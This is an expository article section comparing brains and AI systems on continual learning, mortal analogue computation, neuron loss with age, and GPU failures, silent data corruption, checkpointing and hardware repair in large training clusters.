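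Other methods protect old knowledge by leaving most of the model unchanged. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) adds layers of memory slots to a model and updates only the slots most relevant to the new input. For the same amount learned, this causes less forgetting than changing all the weights. In a follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), changing all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning, while sparse updates did little harm. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) introduces a model called Hope, whose parts change at different speeds, somewhat like the hippocampus and neocortex. IBM reports that Hope outperformed a standard transformer on several language tests, but Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

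A model can even change its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, tested the edits on practice problems and chose whether to submit them. Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had replicated the result when the article appeared.

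### Notes, prompts and retraining

The last row of the table shows how well a system can do without changing any weights. With the right article in its prompt, the model answered slightly better than after any kind of training. Real search systems do worse because they sometimes find the wrong document. The articles together were too long to fit in the model's prompt, so including them all could not have replaced the search.

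A system can also write its own notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents with fixed weights that turn feedback on each task into short written lessons and look them up later. When told only whether they had succeeded, the agents solved 1.6 times as many tasks as a version that used an unchanging store. With corrections after each failure, they solved 2.6 times as many, and they solved 22 of 84 tasks that the other version never solved. Part of this gain probably came from repeated tasks whose solutions were already stored. A second model could also use the first model's notes.

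Written notes work less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) points out that much of a company's expertise exists only in the heads of a few employees. Notes also take up room in the prompt, and rereading stored text makes up most of the tokens that some coding agents process. A model retrained from scratch on old and new data together can build new knowledge into its weights without forgetting the old, and Dohare and colleagues describe such retraining as the most common way to add a lot of data. For a large language model, each retraining can cost millions of dollars, and the model learns nothing between runs.

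External memory is therefore already a good substitute for changing weights when storing written facts, but there is much less evidence that it can replace them for skills built up through long practice. Researchers disagree about how soon better methods will arrive. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In December 2026, Tech.eu still described the models that businesses use as unable to learn continuously. Mark Girolami, chief scientist of a company that sells a remedy, told Tech.eu that the problem was mainly how people design and deploy AI, and not necessarily a fundamental limit.

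Developers would have reasons to keep weights fixed even if forgetting were not a problem. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification. A released model's benchmark results, safety reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. Goodhart similarly argues that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, so earlier tests would not show that it still works.

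### Knowledge that dies with the machine

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described mortal computation, for which self-organisation would be essential. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his definition. On an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware. The same weights give the same results on any suitable machine, so the knowledge in them survives when one machine breaks. Hinton calls this knowledge immortal. In mortal computation, each machine learns to use the peculiarities of its own parts, so what it learns is useless on any other machine.

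Hardware could use much less energy if a trained network didn't have to run identically on every chip. Digital chips use energy to make every transistor behave as a clean 0 or 1. An analogue chip can multiply by passing a current through a component whose conductance represents the weight, and add by joining the currents. But no two components are quite alike, so a weight meant to be 0.50 might act as 0.47 on one chip and 0.54 on the next. If the chip learns using its own components, training corrects for these errors without anyone measuring them. *Mortal Computation* (2023) predicts that this will reduce both energy use and the cost of making hardware, since the parts no longer have to be identical.

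Engineers already face a mild version of the problem. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a network trained in software loses accuracy on an analogue chip, so engineers have to train it, or at least fine-tune it, on the particular system that will run it. Converting signals between analogue and digital form can take more energy than the analogue calculation, which may cancel the energy saved by computing in analogue. Backpropagation also works badly on such chips, because mismatched components distort the corrections it calculates. Researchers are trying other learning methods, such as equilibrium propagation, in which a network settles into its lowest-energy state and learns from that state. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many brain-inspired methods suit analogue hardware but are not necessarily competitive with backpropagation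 on digital machines.

Every mortal machine has to learn for itself, as every child does. If a billion machines each used only as much energy to learn as a human brain uses in 20 years, they would together use 3.5 million gigawatt-hours, about 11,000 times the estimate for training Grok 4. A mortal machine could shorten its training by learning from another machine's answers, as people learn from teachers, and fine-tuning a ready-made network on each chip should take far less energy than training from scratch. Mortal hardware therefore makes most sense for machines that run for years on little power and need only modest training, such as sensors or small robots.

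### Hardware or software

The experiments with genomic networks, continual backpropagation and self-distillation all ran on digital hardware with fixed circuits. A program can represent the strengthening of a synapse by changing a number in memory, pruning by setting that number to zero, and a new connection by adding an entry to a list. To the extent that learning depends on which neurons affect which others, and how strongly, software can reorganise itself as freely as brain tissue can, though perhaps using more energy.

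Hardware needs to self-organise only if, like the brain, it is too irregular to run a standard copy of a program. Digital chips are regular enough to run one. Today's AI lacks a method that lets a large model keep learning for years. The failures so far come from the way training changes weights, which would cause the same problems on a chip that rewired itself. However, software cannot grow a new circuit when an old one wears out. It can only move the work to another circuit.

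## Damage, repair and wear in brains and computers

Work can move to another circuit only while a working one is free. A brain keeps most of its original neurons for life and gets no spare parts, yet many people still think clearly at 80. AI hardware breaks down much sooner, so it depends on replacement parts, stored copies and technicians. How much this difference matters depends on how well brains last, how often chips fail, and how much work each failure destroys.

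### How many neurons people lose

Some influential studies from the 1950s onwards reported heavy losses of neurons with age. *Regional and Gender Study of Neuronal Density in Brain during Aging* lists early estimates of 10–60%, depending on method and type of neuron. The early researchers measured how densely neurons were packed in flat slices of tissue. Density is a poor guide to the total number of neurons because it also changes when tissue shrinks or swells.

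In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen published estimates of the total number of neurons instead. They sampled the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, from 94 Danes aged 18 to 93. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports an average of 19 billion neurons for women and 23 billion for men. The number fell by about 10% over the age range. For an average of 21 billion, that is a loss of 2.1 billion neurons in 75 years, or about 77,000 a day.

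This figure comes from comparing different people, because nobody can count the same person's neurons twice. Individual counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion neurons, which makes a 10% decline hard to measure. *The uniqueness of the human brain* notes that the study did not examine the tissue for disease, so undiagnosed illness could explain some of the loss. Two other counts found no decline with age.

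Some brain regions may lose more neurons with age than others. *Molecular differences in brain regional vulnerability to aging between males and females* estimated the mix of cells in 13 brain regions from people aged 20 to 70. The share of neurons fell significantly with age in eight regions in men and three in women. But the study had about twice as many samples from men, so it could detect smaller changes in them. A falling share also doesn't prove that neurons died, because the share of microglia, the brain's immune cells, rose.

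Some mental abilities decline with age even though the number of neurons stays nearly constant. On average, older people think more slowly and remember new events less well, though their vocabulary holds up. In the Danish brains, the neocortex and the white matter, which holds the long-distance wiring, shrank with age. In a 2022 study of 3,496 Americans aged 65 and over, Jennifer Manly and colleagues estimated that 10% of that age group had dementia, rising to 35% of those aged 90 or more. In Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, some brain areas can lose up to 90% of their neurons.

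### Repair and rerouting

Neurons last partly because they keep replacing worn-out proteins with new ones, which they make using their genes. A mouse replaces half the copies of a typical brain protein within one or two weeks, though a few proteins last for months or longer. A synapse can therefore keep its strength for years while most of its molecules are replaced.

The brain cannot replace most of its neurons. Adults may grow some new ones in the hippocampus, but researchers dispute how many, and the cortex replaces few if any of the neurons it loses. After an injury, surviving neurons strengthen old connections or form new ones, and other areas take over some of what the damaged area did.

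Some people live with only one cerebral hemisphere. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues published scans of six adults who had lost a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery between the ages of three months and 11 years. The usual brain networks were still recognisable in the remaining half, with stronger connections between them than in other people. This is surprising because many abilities normally use both hemispheres. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) notes that understanding other people typically involves matching regions in the two hemispheres.

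Six people are too few to show how often such recovery happens. The volunteers had to be well enough to take part, and they had surgery while their brains were still developing. Epilepsy may also have shifted some functions to the healthy side before surgery. Adults can recover too. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke led surgeons to disconnect one hemisphere. He had stronger connections between all seven networks in his remaining hemisphere than 20 healthy people did. But he was a single patient, and the researchers describe him as high-functioning.

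Studies of larger groups of stroke patients show more limited recovery. The Copenhagen Stroke Study followed 1,197 people in the 1990s. About a fifth died in hospital, and 95% of the survivors reached their best level of everyday function within about 13 weeks, though many remained disabled. Some of the early improvement comes from swelling going down and blood flow returning rather than from rerouting.

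### How often AI hardware fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a language model with 405 billion parameters, contains one of the most detailed public records of hardware failure. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the training stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

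| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU main memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Everything else | 30 |

Meta attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%. GPU problems of all kinds account for 268 interruptions, which is 64% rather than the 58.7% Meta reports.

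The 16,384 GPUs ran for 54 days, a total of 884,736 GPU-days, or about 2,420 GPU-years. The 268 failures in that time work out to 0.11 per GPU per year, so a single GPU would interrupt the work about once every nine years. The whole machine stops every few hours because training is synchronous. All the GPUs must finish a step and combine their results before any can start the next, so one failure holds up thousands of working chips.

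Other clusters can be compared in the same way, assuming eight GPUs per server. The figures for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The figures for two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024). The newest figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

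| Meta cluster or training run | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Failures per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | over 23 | over 1.0 |
| RSC-1 | about 16,000 | 6.5 | 0.30 |
| RSC-2 | about 8,000 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.8 | 0.17 |
| Recurring training job, 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs, 2026 | 100,000 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

These rates include failures outside the GPU, and the sources count failures differently. Even so, reliability seems to have improved a lot since OPT, though not steadily. On RSC-1, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 within a year as faults appeared and engineers fixed them. New hardware can also be unreliable at first. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the failure rate of training on Meta's new AMD chips more than halved from its peak as engineers dealt with problems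 that appeared only at large scale.

The last two rows, both from Salpekar and colleagues, are hard to reconcile. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, but the researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes. Larger machines may fail in additional ways, or the estimate may be based on less reliable hardware.

Most failures don't destroy a chip. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, a GPU Nvidia first sold in 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a restart or other software fix. Five processors, two network cards and one GPU needed replacing. Losing only one of 128 GPUs suggests that age alone need not make chips unreliable, but the operators had tested the chips beforehand, and those with early defects had probably failed already. Owners often replace GPUs long before they stop working, because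 newer ones do more work per watt.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Sometimes a chip produces a wrong answer without reporting a fault, which is called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traces most such errors in large training runs to hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Silent data corruption caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that it occurred once every week or two during Gemini training.

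In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors of this kind, and engineers traced them to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Finding the cause of such errors took several hours to several days. Meta now also runs the same training steps repeatedly on individual servers, with all randomness removed, and looks for machines whose results differ.

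During training, one faulty chip can damage the whole model because the GPUs combine their corrections to the weights at every step. The error then enters every copy of the weights, and the next backup preserves it. Even when training seems normal, the weights can drift away from those that error-free hardware would have produced.

Error-correcting memory cannot catch a result that was already wrong when the chip stored it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates for over three million simulator-hours and found that most of the corrupted numbers had more than one wrong bit. Tests that flip a single bit therefore fail to reproduce many of these errors.

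Software can catch some of these errors by watching for abnormal corrections. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step when an abnormal correction appears could largely undo the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates protection on the most vulnerable calculations, which added 1.65–6.76% to the running time. Both studies used models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than those companies train on thousands of GPUs.

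### How computers survive faults

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data, commonly 8 for every 64. Each extra bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the checks that include it fail, and the pattern of failures shows which bit to flip back. The usual code corrects one wrong bit and detects two.

When a GPU detects two memory errors, it can replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days and found that such mechanisms limited the effect on running programs 70.6% of the time. Memory errors were over 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the GPU, but memory was the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The difference may be because Cui and colleagues' results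 come mostly from older chips.

Training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights and other settings from which the work can restart. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If saving takes time w, and N servers each fail r times a day, the best interval is approximately

Δt = √(2w / Nr).

If restarting takes time u, the useful share of the running time is roughly

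(1 − Nr(u + Δt/2)) / (1 + w/Δt).

At RSC-1's failure rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 108 minutes. If saving and restarting each took five minutes, the best interval between saves would be 33 minutes, and the job would spend only 70% of its time on useful work. If saving took ten seconds, the job could save every six minutes, and the useful share would rise to 90%.

Some companies already do better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves its progress after every training step, which slows training by less than 0.9%, and keeps spare machines running, ready to take over. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful work.

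At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything takes about ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to useful work. Salpekar and colleagues avoid this by dividing the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. If one group fails, the others continue, and the repaired group copies its weights from them when it returns. This cuts the delay to three minutes and raises the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. Their evidence that the method doesn't harm the finished model comes from tests on 256 GPUs.

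Spare machines cost money even when nothing breaks. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 servers, with four in reserve, that had hardware problems almost every week. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job would need spares equal to 5–20% of the machines it uses, which in their example cost over $1 million a month. Servers that worked 99.9% of the time instead of 99.5% would need only a quarter as many spares.

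### Damage inside a model

Replacement hardware is useful only if the model's weights survive. Engineers often prune models, deliberately removing weights to make them smaller. *SparseGPT* (2023) removed at least half the weights of language models with up to 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Unlike ageing or accidents, the method chooses which weights to remove and adjusts the others to compensate, so its results don't show that models tolerate damage better than brains.

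Removing whole layers does more damage. *PIP* (2025) measures this damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Removing 12.5% of a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its perplexity from 16.9 to 20.4, and removing 29.2% raised it to 98.9. Pruned models can also get stuck repeating the same phrases, although *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that changing a few tokens at the start of a loop often prevented it.

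A few of a language model's weights matter far more than the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single parameter could raise perplexity a thousandfold and lower a model's test scores to the level of guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published for five models, and all five collapsed. In one 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, though the score on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

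Subramanian and colleagues also removed the largest weights from five other models, with no measurable effect, and concluded that the problem is not universal. But size alone may be a poor way to find critical weights, so those models could still have some. Units larger than single weights can be critical too. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing just 3 of 6,144 experts made the output repetitive and uninformative, according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*.

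Brains also have weak points, such as the brainstem, where a small bleed can kill a person who would have survived a larger one in the cortex. Brains still seem to tolerate scattered damage better than these models do, since no single synapse is known to be essential to a person's speech. But a random fault in one of 7 billion weights is very unlikely to hit a critical one, and a computer can reload the correct value from a copy. A stroke patient who has lost words has to relearn them, if that is possible.

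### Circuits that repair themselves

The spare rows in GPU memory are a simple, widely used form of self-repair. Researchers have tried more ambitious forms on a small scale. In 2013, engineers at the California Institute of Technology described a radio amplifier with sensors and a small control circuit on the same chip. When they destroyed parts of the amplifier with a laser, the control circuit tried different settings for the remaining parts and recovered much of the performance in less than a second. The chip had about 100,000 transistors, whereas an H100 has 80 billion.

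A team at the University of Illinois repaired the material itself by covering a thin gold wire with tiny capsules of liquid metal. When the wire cracked, the capsules burst, and the metal flowed into the gap and restored the current. This worked for one simple conductor, but an advanced chip has billions of features much smaller than the capsules, and no one has shown that such a chip can regrow a transistor.

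In a project called Embryonics, engineers in Lausanne built circuits from identical cells, each of which held the plan for the whole circuit. When a cell failed, the others shifted roles so that a spare filled the gap. The team used this method to run a digital clock. It requires spare cells and room to store the plan in every cell, and the circuit fails once the spares run out.

### When replacement is enough

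A data centre can run reliably without durable chips, because technicians replace broken parts, software restarts the work, and copied weights restore everything the model had learned by the last save. The overhead is modest. Even if it took 20% more machines, that would be small compared with the hundredfold or thousandfold differences between some estimates of the computing power a brain needs.

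This arrangement relies on people, factories and supply chains for repair, rather than on the device itself. If supplies stopped, the number of working machines would gradually fall. Meta's 148 faulty GPUs correspond to 6% of the chips per year. At that rate, half the chips would be gone in 11 years if every fault required a replacement. Many of the faults were probably temporary, so the real decline would be slower. A brain also depends on outside supplies, and much more urgently, since neurons begin to die within minutes without oxygen, while a computer can lose power for a month and still have its weights on disk.

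Remote machines are a harder test because nobody can reach them to replace parts. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on eight GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure. An unattended machine would at least have to restart itself after a failure, and it could also carry spares. If it needed one working GPU for 20 years and each GPU failed at a rate of 6% a year, it would need 1.2 replacements on average. Four spares would give it a 99% chance of lasting that long, provided that unused chips do not deteriorate and the circuit that switches between them never fails. Radiation in space or heat in a desert could make the failure rate much higher.

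Some computers have run for years without anyone visiting them. Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney in 2018 and raised it two years later. The servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody disturbed them. The space probe Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and began sending unreadable data in November 2023. Engineers traced the fault to a damaged memory chip. The chip did not repair itself, but they restored the data from 24 billion kilometres away by sending instructions to move its software to other parts of the memory.

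Backups are less useful for a machine that learns on its own and has no connection to send copies over. If such a robot breaks down after a year of practice, its owner can restore only the weights it last saved somewhere safe. For Hinton's mortal machines, a copy would be useless. Durable hardware would be worth paying for in both cases.
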